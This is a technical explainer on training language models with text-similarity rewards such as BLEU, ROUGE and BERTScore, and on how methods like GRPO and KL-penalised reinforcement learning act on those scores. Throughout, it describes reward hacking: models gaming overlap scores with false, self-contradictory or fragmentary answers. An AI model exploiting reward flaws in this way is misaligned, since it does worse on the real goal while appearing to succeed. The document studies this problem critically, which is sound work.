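# Training language models on text-similarity rewards and other cheap proxies

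## What similarity scores measure and why they are used as rewards

A text-similarity reward measures how closely a language model's answer resembles a reference, a text that people accept as a good answer to the same request. Training on this reward changes the model so that its later answers score higher. The best-known similarity scores are BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summarization. Researchers designed both to compare finished systems and only later used them to train systems.

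Recent papers still use text similarity as a reward. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, graded poems and meeting summaries entirely by their word overlap with a reference. *EVA* (2026) used word overlap to grade answers to open-ended questions about videos. Word overlap serves as a proxy because quality is hard to measure, but it isn't what makes a poem good. How much the quality of a model's output improves when it learns to raise the score remains an open question.

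### Why a model needs a score at all

A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This alone does not make it a useful translator or assistant, since it may continue a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further, most directly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict a reference text word by word. SFT needs no score because the reference supplies the right next word at every step, but the model learns only from texts that someone else wrote. To learn from its own attempts, it needs a grade for each one. This grade is called the reward, and the general method is called reinforcement learning.

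A program can easily grade some tasks, for example by comparing the final number in a maths answer with the known solution or by running a piece of code against tests. Open-ended writing has no equivalent check. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a lack of objective criteria. A long answer has to balance coherence, fluency and informativeness, and no simple rule captures any of them. Translation and summarising are also hard to grade, though they look more constrained. A sentence has many good translations and an article many good summaries, so a mismatch with one of them is only weak evidence that an output is bad.

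The true goal is the quality that developers want. People can judge this quality at least roughly, so careful human judgement is the usual way to estimate it. A proxy reward is a measurable score that replaces the true goal in training. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, use R* for human judgement, the ground-truth reward, and R for the reward that a system trains on, which should be as close to R* as possible.

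Researchers don't use R* directly because it would take too much labour. In *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper that introduced the score, Lin estimated that even simple manual grading for one large summarisation contest would take over 3,000 hours. In a single training run, Li and colleagues sampled four answers to each of nearly 30,000 prompts, or about 118,000 answers. Grading them at one minute each would take almost 2,000 hours.

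### Scores that count shared words

BLEU and ROUGE are overlap scores: they count the words, or runs of words, that an answer shares with the reference. A run of n consecutive words is an n-gram. BLEU combines the matches for several lengths of run with a penalty for short answers:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big)$$

Here p_n is the n-gram precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so an answer that repeats "the" twenty times gains nothing from the repetition. N is usually 4. The weights w_n are normally equal, which makes the exponential a geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty. With c for the length of the answer and r for the length of the reference, it is 1 when c is greater than r, and otherwise

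$$\text{BP} = e^{\,1 - r/c}$$

Without the brevity penalty, a one-word answer could reach a one-word precision of 100 per cent. Because BLEU takes a geometric mean, the score is zero if any single p_n is zero. BLEU was designed to add up matches over an entire test set, where zeros are rare. A reward grades one answer at a time, which makes zeros more common, so implementers usually smooth the counts.

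ROUGE is a family of scores that began from recall, the share of the reference that turns up in the answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference X of m words and an answer Y of n words,

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

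R is recall, P is precision, and β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The early summarisation contests set β so high that only recall counted. With β = 1 the formula becomes F1, 2RP/(R + P), which current training papers tend to use.

Lin's example shows that the longest common subsequence lets ROUGE-L distinguish sentences that ROUGE-2 scores equally. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score, although they report different deaths. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. ROUGE-L does less well with "the gunman police killed", which also gets 0.5, because only one of its two matching fragments can belong to the longest common subsequence.

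Neither score represents meaning, so a synonym counts as a miss and "not" counts as much as "the". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". The paper also points out that swapping cause and effect, from "A because B" to "B because A", lowers BLEU only slightly when A and B are long phrases, since nearly all the short runs of words stay the same.

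### Scores that compare vectors

The obvious remedy is to compare meanings, and embeddings are an attempt at that. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a neural network produces for a word or a whole text, and the network's training tends to place related texts near one another. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

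The numerator multiplies the vectors component by component and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction matters and the result lies between −1 and 1. When each whole text is embedded as a single vector, this one number has to capture every difference between the two texts.

BERTScore applies the cosine one level down, to tokens (words or pieces of words). A network such as BERT gives each token a vector that depends on its surroundings, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about money and a sentence about rivers. Each reference token x_i then pairs with whichever answer token y_j lies closest to it, and the same happens in the other direction:

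$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In these formulas, |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens in the reference and the answer. The word "imported" can now earn credit as a match for "foreign". An optional weighting makes rare words count for more. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version that subtracts the average score of randomly paired sentences. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing their ranking.

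BERTScore averages similarity over tokens, so one missing word lowers the score only slightly, however much it changes the meaning. If an answer drops the word "not", every remaining token still has a close match in the reference, so precision stays high. Recall loses only part of one term, because the "not" in the reference still gets some credit from the most similar token in the answer.

### One sentence, three letters apart

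Suppose the reference is "the drug does not cause sleepiness". The answer "the drug does cause sleepiness" is false and possibly dangerous, while "it will not make you drowsy" is correct.

All five words of the false answer appear in the reference in the same order, so its recall is 5/6, its precision is 5/5, and its ROUGE-L F1 is 10/11, or 0.91. The correct answer shares only the word "not" with the reference, so its recall, precision and F1 are all 1/6, or 0.17. Other overlap scores give similar results.

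| Score | "the drug does cause sleepiness" (false) | "it will not make you drowsy" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L recall only | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| BLEU, runs of one and two words | 0.71 | 0 |
| Mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L F1 | 0.83 | 0.11 |

*EVA* used the formula in the last row as its reward for open-ended questions. Standard BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words and uses no smoothing, gives both answers zero because neither shares a four-word run with the reference. That is no better as a training signal, because a model cannot learn from a score that is the same for the right answer and the wrong one.

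Embeddings ought to do better here, but the evidence is mixed. The closest measured case is *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit of software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. In an instruction that began "Withhold the study drug", changing "Withhold" to "Administer" left a cosine similarity of 0.9608 between the two versions. The software was meant to flag scores below 0.60, but it flagged none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. Weakening "must" to "should", or altering a quantity, did more to defeat the check than negation did.

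*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to how embeddings are learned. The network learns to represent words from the contexts they appear in, and "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" appear in nearly the same contexts. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine embedding models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters had judged a paraphrase of it almost identical in meaning, at 0.96 out of 1, but eight of the models rated the sentence's negation as more similar to it than the paraphrase, and the ninth rated them equally. One widely used model, gte-large, gave the paraphrase 0.86 and the negation 0.95.

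Embeddings can represent negation to some extent. Across a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as near-equivalent, Cao found the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation was in about 77 per cent of cases. Frias found that the two strongest of nine embedding set-ups could tell a reversal from a paraphrase fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original, though the study is small, with ten pairs per condition and a single author. But in ordinary language, reversing a sentence usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of its words. In Frias's material, a natural reversal shared about 72 per cent of its vocabulary with the original and a full restatement about 6 per cent. For the drug sentences, the figures are 83 and 9 per cent. When Frias compared natural reversals and restatements, the reversal stayed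 closer to the original in all 180 comparisons, including those with the strong models.

Embedding similarity penalizes paraphrases less than BLEU does, but it still has much of BLEU's weakness in detecting small edits that change the meaning. Some developers have therefore added other components to the reward. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, combines cosine similarity with a check for contradiction and a comparison of the named entities in the two answers.

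### Why developers use them anyway

Similarity scores are used as rewards partly because they are fast to compute. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLEU was up to 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The fastest BLEU implementation took 0.0008 seconds per answer, against 0.0393 for the reward model. The implementation used in training took 0.0048 seconds, which is about eight times faster than the reward model. Both ratios overstate the time saved over a whole training run, because the model still has to write every answer before it can be scored. The larger saving is probably that BLEU doesn't require a second large network in memory or the human comparisons needed to train one. One reward model that Li and colleagues used as a baseline was trained on 80,000 examples.

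Overlap scores are also easy to inspect. Anyone can recompute them by hand, as with the drug sentences, and see which words raised the score, so they can look for flaws before training starts. Embedding scores lack this advantage because a cosine of 0.96 combines hundreds of components that have no readable meaning on their own.

Finally, the scores require only references, which many datasets already contain. Parallel corpora include translations, news archives include summaries, and a strong language model can write references for almost anything else. However, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that for hard open-ended tasks, a high-quality reference can cost more than a preference judgement. Böhm and colleagues also note that most large summarisation datasets offer only one reference per document, so a single text has to represent every good answer.

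ROUGE ranks summarisation systems reliably when its scores are averaged over many documents, which was its original purpose. But it can hardly separate good summaries of the same document from mediocre ones, and training depends on that comparison.

Two kinds of trained scorer are alternatives to the simple formulas. One is the reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score an answer without a reference. It typically learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt and is trained to score the answer people preferred higher than the one they rejected.

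A learned metric is a network trained to rate text, often against a reference and using human ratings. BLEURT, for example, passes the reference and the answer through BERT and predicts a quality score. Training on human ratings does not remove every blind spot. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) found that a later version, BLEURT-20, still gave a negated sentence a score of 0.67.

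### When the score and the goal come apart

All of these scores are proxies, and an imperfect proxy can still be useful. An answer with the right content will often share words with a good reference, so a model that learns to raise its overlap may also give better answers. The risk is over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings better results on the true goal. The proxy score keeps rising while human judgements of the same answers level off and then fall.

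Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws while doing worse on the true goal. It doesn't require intent, because training makes any kind of answer that scores well more likely, even a defective one.

How vulnerable overlap scores are to reward hacking is disputed. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) argues that fixed rules drawn from a reference greatly reduce it compared with a learned reward model. The argument has some merit, since a fixed rule has no learned network to exploit, but the rule itself can have flaws that a model can exploit. Consider a third answer about the drug: "the drug does not cause sleepiness the drug does cause sleepiness". It contradicts itself and is useless to a patient, yet its ROUGE-L recall is 1, the maximum. Its F1, which also counts precision, is 0.71, still more than four times the score of the correct "it will not make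 you drowsy".

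## How a score changes the model

A ROUGE score of 0.91 affects a model only when a training method uses it to change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network that determine what it writes. Several methods do this, and they can produce different models from the same scores.

They share a common form. A language model is a policy: for a prompt x, it gives every possible answer y a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of its successive words. These probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters θ, so a program can compute the gradient ∇log π(y|x), the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, treats SFT and the main reinforcement learning methods as versions of one update. Leaving aside a division by the answer's length, it is

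$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\big[\,c(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here D is the source of the answers, and c is a coefficient that makes an answer more likely when positive and less likely when negative. In SFT the answers are the references and c is always 1. The other methods differ in where they get answers and how they compute c from the score.

### Exposure bias and scores without a slope

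Researchers began training neural text generators on BLEU and ROUGE around 2015 because they saw two faults in SFT. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called one of them exposure bias. During SFT the network predicts each word from the reference's earlier words, but in use it predicts from the words it has already generated. An early mistake therefore produces a context that did not occur in training, and errors accumulate.

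The other fault was a mismatch between training and testing. Researchers ranked systems by BLEU or ROUGE but could not train on those scores directly, because ordinary training needs a gradient and the gradient of these scores is zero or undefined. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the model's chosen words, and therefore the score, unchanged. When it does change a word, the score jumps.

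Reinforcement learning avoids both problems, since the model trains on its own sentences and the score doesn't have to be differentiable. But with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, a randomly initialised model almost never writes a sentence worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain reinforcement learning to converge in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, starts with SFT. It then uses the score to train the last two or three words of each sentence, while still training the earlier words to imitate the reference. MIXER extends the scored part towards the start of the sentence a few words at a time, until it covers the whole sentence.

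MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on a headline-writing task from 13.0 to 16.2, and BLEU on German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7. But the gains were specific to the score used in training. The headline model trained on ROUGE reached a BLEU of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the model trained by imitation alone and 9.32 for the one trained on BLEU. If both scores measured quality, training on one should not have lowered the other this much.

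### The policy gradient and its baseline

MIXER's reinforcement step is a policy gradient. The aim is to raise the expected reward, the average score of the answers the model would write. Since ∇π = π∇log π,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The prompt x is left out for brevity. The score r appears only as a multiplier, so any scoring method can be used. In practice, the trainer samples one or a few answers, multiplies each answer's gradient by its score, and takes a small step.

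This is correct on average but very noisy. ROUGE is never negative, so every sampled answer with any overlap gets a push upwards, even a bad one, and better answers win only because their pushes are larger. Subtracting a baseline b, so that the coefficient becomes r − b, makes below-average answers less likely straight away. The baseline does not bias the result as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled answer, because probabilities always sum to one:

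$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

MIXER used a small additional model to predict the baseline. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) used a simpler baseline, the score of the model's greedy output, which is the text it produces by taking the most likely word at every step. Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the greedy one.

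For example, suppose the reference is "the drug does not cause sleepiness" and the model has only two possible answers. It gives the correct "it will not make you drowsy" a probability of 90 per cent and the false "the drug does cause sleepiness" 10 per cent. The reward is ROUGE-L F1, which is 0.17 for the correct sentence and 0.91 for the false one. The greedy output is the correct sentence, so the baseline is 0.17. When the model samples the correct sentence, the coefficient is zero and nothing changes. When it samples the false sentence, the coefficient is +0.74. Once the false sentence becomes the greedy output, the baseline rises to 0.91 and the correct sentence gets a coefficient of −0.74.

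Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr, an overlap score for captions that gives rare phrases more weight. One model's CIDEr score rose from 90.9 after SFT to 106.3, and its BLEU and ROUGE-L scores improved too. Training the same model on METEOR, another overlap score, lowered its CIDEr score to 80.5. They also ran into an early case of reward hacking. When the scoring ignored the end-of-sentence marker, fragments such as "with a" accounted for most of the gain, even though their version of CIDEr had built-in defences against gaming. Counting the marker as a word fixed the problem.

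Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, applied the self-critical method to ROUGE and added the ordinary SFT loss to keep the summaries readable. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, changed the baseline from the greedy score to the average score of the other captions sampled for the same image, and got better results without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) also used the mean reward of the sampled captions as the baseline.

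### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training, a method from machine translation, adjusts a whole set of candidate answers together. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used it to compare translation metrics as training signals. For a source sentence x with reference y*, the risk is

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{y \in C(x)} P_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Delta(y, y^*)$$

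where Δ is a loss, for example one minus the score. In principle C(x) contains every possible translation. Yan and colleagues used 12, which they found by beam search, a procedure that keeps several promising partial sentences at each step instead of one.

Implementers usually rescale the candidates' probabilities to sum to one. With Q for the rescaled probabilities and r̄ for the average score under Q, lowering the risk means following

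$$\sum_{y\in C(x)} Q(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This is the policy gradient computed exactly over a short list of sentences, and the formula already includes the baseline, r̄. In the drug example, r̄ is 0.24. The false sentence gets 0.1 × (0.91 − 0.24), or +0.067, and the correct one gets −0.067. Beam search returns sentences to which the model already assigns high probability, so the update is less noisy, but training is less likely to discover unusual sentences.

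### GRPO

Today's best-known descendant of these methods is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Its parent, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the baseline. GRPO does without this network. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

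$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result A_i is the answer's advantage, and every token of the answer receives it. The full objective adds two restraints:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\text{KL}_{i,t}\Big\}$$

The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 based on one batch. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

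*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and used β = 0.04. It made only one update per batch, so ρ was still 1 when the update was made and clipping had no effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that large groups are common because an answer's advantage comes entirely from comparing it with the other answers in its group.

For a group of just the two drug sentences, the mean score is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the false sentence gets an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1. Adding the self-contradictory answer from earlier, which scores 0.71, changes the advantages to +1.01 for the false sentence, +0.36 for the contradiction and −1.36 for the correct sentence. GRPO then makes the correct sentence less likely and the other two more likely.

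In a group of two, any two different scores become advantages of +1 and −1, however close they are. Two equally good paraphrases that score 0.41 and 0.40 because of chance differences in wording would affect the model as strongly as scores of 0.91 and 0.17. In a larger group, the advantages also depend on how the answers split. If one answer in eight is the false sentence and the other seven are the correct one, the false sentence gets +2.65 and each correct one −0.38. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same effect for right-or-wrong rewards, where dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages in groups whose answers are almost all right or almost all wrong.

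*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and also finds a length bias. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long bad answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. In the paper's experiments on maths problems, incorrect answers became much shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. Without the division by the standard deviation, the drug sentences would get +0.37 and −0.37, and the two close paraphrases only ±0.005.

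The division also changes the training objective. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, training in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, the probability of a correct answer, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. It is less clear whether this matters much in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on school maths. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526, and Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, a gap no larger than the spread between runs. But school maths answers are right or wrong, so the scores in a group either reflect a real difference or are all the same. ROUGE scores will nearly always differ, so the division is probably riskier with similarity rewards than these results suggest.

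### Best-of-n and filtered fine-tuning

The simplest use of a score does not change the model's parameters. Best-of-n selection samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The false drug sentence scores higher than every correct one, so selection keeps it whenever it appears. If it has a 10 per cent chance on each draw, it appears at least once in 16 draws about 81 per cent of the time. Selection then usually returns the wrong answer, even though the model gives the right one nine times in ten.

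Best-of-n on ROUGE cannot run on a new question from a user, because there is no reference to score against. It is still useful in experiments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare the effects of optimizing harder for ROUGE and for learned reward models.

A score can also be used to select training data. In filtered fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the trainer uses the score to choose which to keep for SFT. The coefficient is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails. For maths, the obvious filter is whether the final result is correct, and *DeepSeekMath* used that filter. ROUGE has no natural pass mark, so a trainer has to set a threshold or keep the best few answers to each prompt. Keeping only the best of n answers teaches the model to write in one attempt what best-of-n selection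 would have picked.

### What a KL penalty aims for

Without any restraint, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. For ROUGE-L F1, the highest-scoring answer is the reference itself, word for word, but the model has no access to the reference when it writes. It has to find answers that score well against whatever the reference might be, and training can only reinforce answers the model samples. In the drug example, the model never samples the reference, and the false sentence scores highest among the answers it does sample.

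The usual restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It keeps the policy varied, and it keeps the answers close to the kind on which the reward model trained. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

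A little rearrangement gives the best possible policy. Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm,

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum Z makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

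and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is π = π*. This policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. Korbak and Perez interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

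For any two answers, Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The false drug sentence scores 0.742 more than the correct one. With β = 0.25 the exponential factor is e^2.97, which weights the false sentence about 19 times as heavily as the correct one. With β = 1 the false sentence gets about twice the weight. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the false sentence a probability of 10 per cent, the optimum gives it 19 per cent at β = 1 and 68 per cent at β = 0.25. In this example, the false sentence is the more likely of the two when β is below about 0.34.

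The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the score. If BLEU is scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, β must be a hundred times as large to give the same result.

### Weighting examples by their reward

The formula for π* suggests a shortcut. A trainer can sample answers from the starting model, weight each one by exp(r/β), and run ordinary SFT on the weighted examples. This is reward-weighted regression, a method with roots in robotics. It maximises

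$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\log\pi_\theta(y) = Z\sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

The last sum is the objective of SFT on examples drawn from π*, and it is largest when π equals π*. Exponential reward weighting therefore has the same optimal distribution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the examples come from a fixed dataset rather than the starting model, that dataset's distribution replaces π₀.

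The two methods minimise the KL divergence between the policy π and this target π* in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*), which heavily penalises answers that are very unlikely under the target, so a policy that cannot match the target exactly may concentrate on one part of it. Reward weighting minimises KL(π*‖π), which penalises giving too little probability to any answer the target includes, so the policy spreads out to cover the whole target.

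*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) derives this relation for a method called RAML. Its target distribution is proportional to exp(r/τ), where the temperature τ plays the role of β and there is no factor for the starting model. This corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for variety instead of a penalty for moving away from π₀. At τ = 0, the target puts all its probability on the reference, and RAML becomes plain SFT.

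RAML doesn't need to sample from the model. In the main experiments the reward was minus the edit distance, the number of words or sounds one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The program chooses how many edits to make, and τ controls how strongly it favours small numbers. It then applies the edits at random to the reference and trains the model on the damaged text as if it were correct. Norouzi and colleagues were surprised by how much damage helped. In speech recognition τ = 0.9 worked best, reducing the error rate from 22.2 to 19.9 per cent, although it left almost no target of 20 sounds intact. In English–French translation, where the edits only replaced words, average BLEU rose from 36.5 to 36.9.

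The gain in speech recognition is convincing because the error rate is close to the true goal there. The translation gain is less convincing, since it is only 0.4 points and BLEU is itself a proxy. RAML's target also has no term for fluency or truth. Deleting "not" from the drug reference makes it false with one edit, while the correct paraphrase "it will not make you drowsy" takes six. At τ = 0.9, the false sentence would be about 260 times as likely as the paraphrase to serve as a training target, regardless of the probability the starting model gave either.

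### Where the methods differ in practice

The methods give the two drug sentences different coefficients from the same pair of scores. The weights in the last two rows add up to one.

| Method | "the drug does cause sleepiness" (false) | "it will not make you drowsy" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critical, greedy output correct | +0.74 | 0 |
| Minimum risk, 10 and 90 per cent | +0.067 | −0.067 |
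| GRPO, group of two | +1 | −1 |
| GRPO without the division by standard deviation | +0.37 | −0.37 |
| Fine-tuning on the better of two | 1 | 0 |
| Reward-weighted, β = 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Reward-weighted, β = 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

All of these methods train the model towards the false sentence, since none can correct a score that ranks the answers wrongly. The amount of damage depends on where the samples come from, whether the method lowers the probability of some answers, and how far it lets the policy move from its starting point.

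Policy gradients and GRPO need fresh samples from the current model throughout training, which is slow, while RAML and one-round reward weighting can prepare all their examples in advance. Models generally learn more from fresh samples. *DeepSeekMath* compared filtered fine-tuning on answers from the original SFT model with the same method on answers from the model as it changed. The two performed similarly early on, when their samples were still alike, but the version with fresh samples did clearly better later. Fresh samples also speed up reward hacking when the score is flawed. Once the model starts to write a defective answer that scores well, it samples that answer more often, and training reinforces it again. A fixed set of examples avoids this feedback loop, though the model may still generalise from flaws in those examples.

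Negative coefficients exist only in the policy-gradient family and in minimum risk training. Filtered and reward-weighted training lower an answer's probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of others. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO beat filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples, and attributes the gain to GRPO's varying and negative coefficients. The comparison does not isolate their effect, because GRPO took its rewards from a trained reward model while the filter used a plain check of the answer. Negative updates also make more sense in maths, where an answer marked wrong is wrong, than with overlap scores, where many low-scoring answers are good paraphrases. GRPO makes these paraphrases less likely, while a filter only fails to learn from them.

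One round of reward weighting can move the model no further than π*. Each further round, using samples from the new model, multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so four exact rounds at β = 1 produce the same model as one round at β = 0.25. Best-of-n also has a limit. When no two scores tie, its KL divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16.

A policy gradient without a penalty has no such limit, so training keeps moving the model until someone stops it. Even with a penalty, the limit may be far from the starting model. For the drug sentences, with a β of 0.04, the correct answer would have a probability below one in ten million at the optimum, though real training stops long before that. The stopping point can matter more than β, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping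 at the same KL divergence.

Many recent GRPO recipes drop the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for maths with tools. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the penalty keeps the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, but that a rule that checks the final answer is accurate everywhere, so the penalty only uses up memory and computing time. A developer could easily drop the penalty for ROUGE too, since it is also a fixed rule, but this reasoning doesn't apply because ROUGE is not accurate everywhere.

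## The case against training on overlap scores

Critics of overlap rewards argue that BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores measure surface features that a model can supply without writing any better. A good summary tends to share words with the reference, but a bad one can share them too. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, turned this into two criteria for a score. It should be high for text that people consider good, and it should be high only for such text.

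Researchers who compare finished systems often need only the first criterion, as long as nobody built those systems to exploit the score. Training depends on the second, because it makes high-scoring text more common whether or not the text is good, and a better training method only does this faster. Overlap scores don't reliably meet even the first criterion. Liu and colleagues point out that human captions scored lower than those of the programs that won a 2015 captioning contest, even though the human captions were much better.

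### Summaries that scored higher and read worse

The best-known evidence comes from the summarisation experiment that Paulus and colleagues ran in 2017. They trained a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with their human-written summaries. One version learned only by imitating the references. Starting from that version, they trained a second on ROUGE-L alone and a third on a mixed loss:

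$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{ml}}$$

Here L_rl is the policy-gradient loss and L_ml is the ordinary SFT loss. γ is set to 0.9984, but it also corrects for the difference in size between the two losses, so a value this close to 1 doesn't necessarily mean there is almost no imitation.

They then picked 100 test articles at random. Five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which model had written it.

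| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

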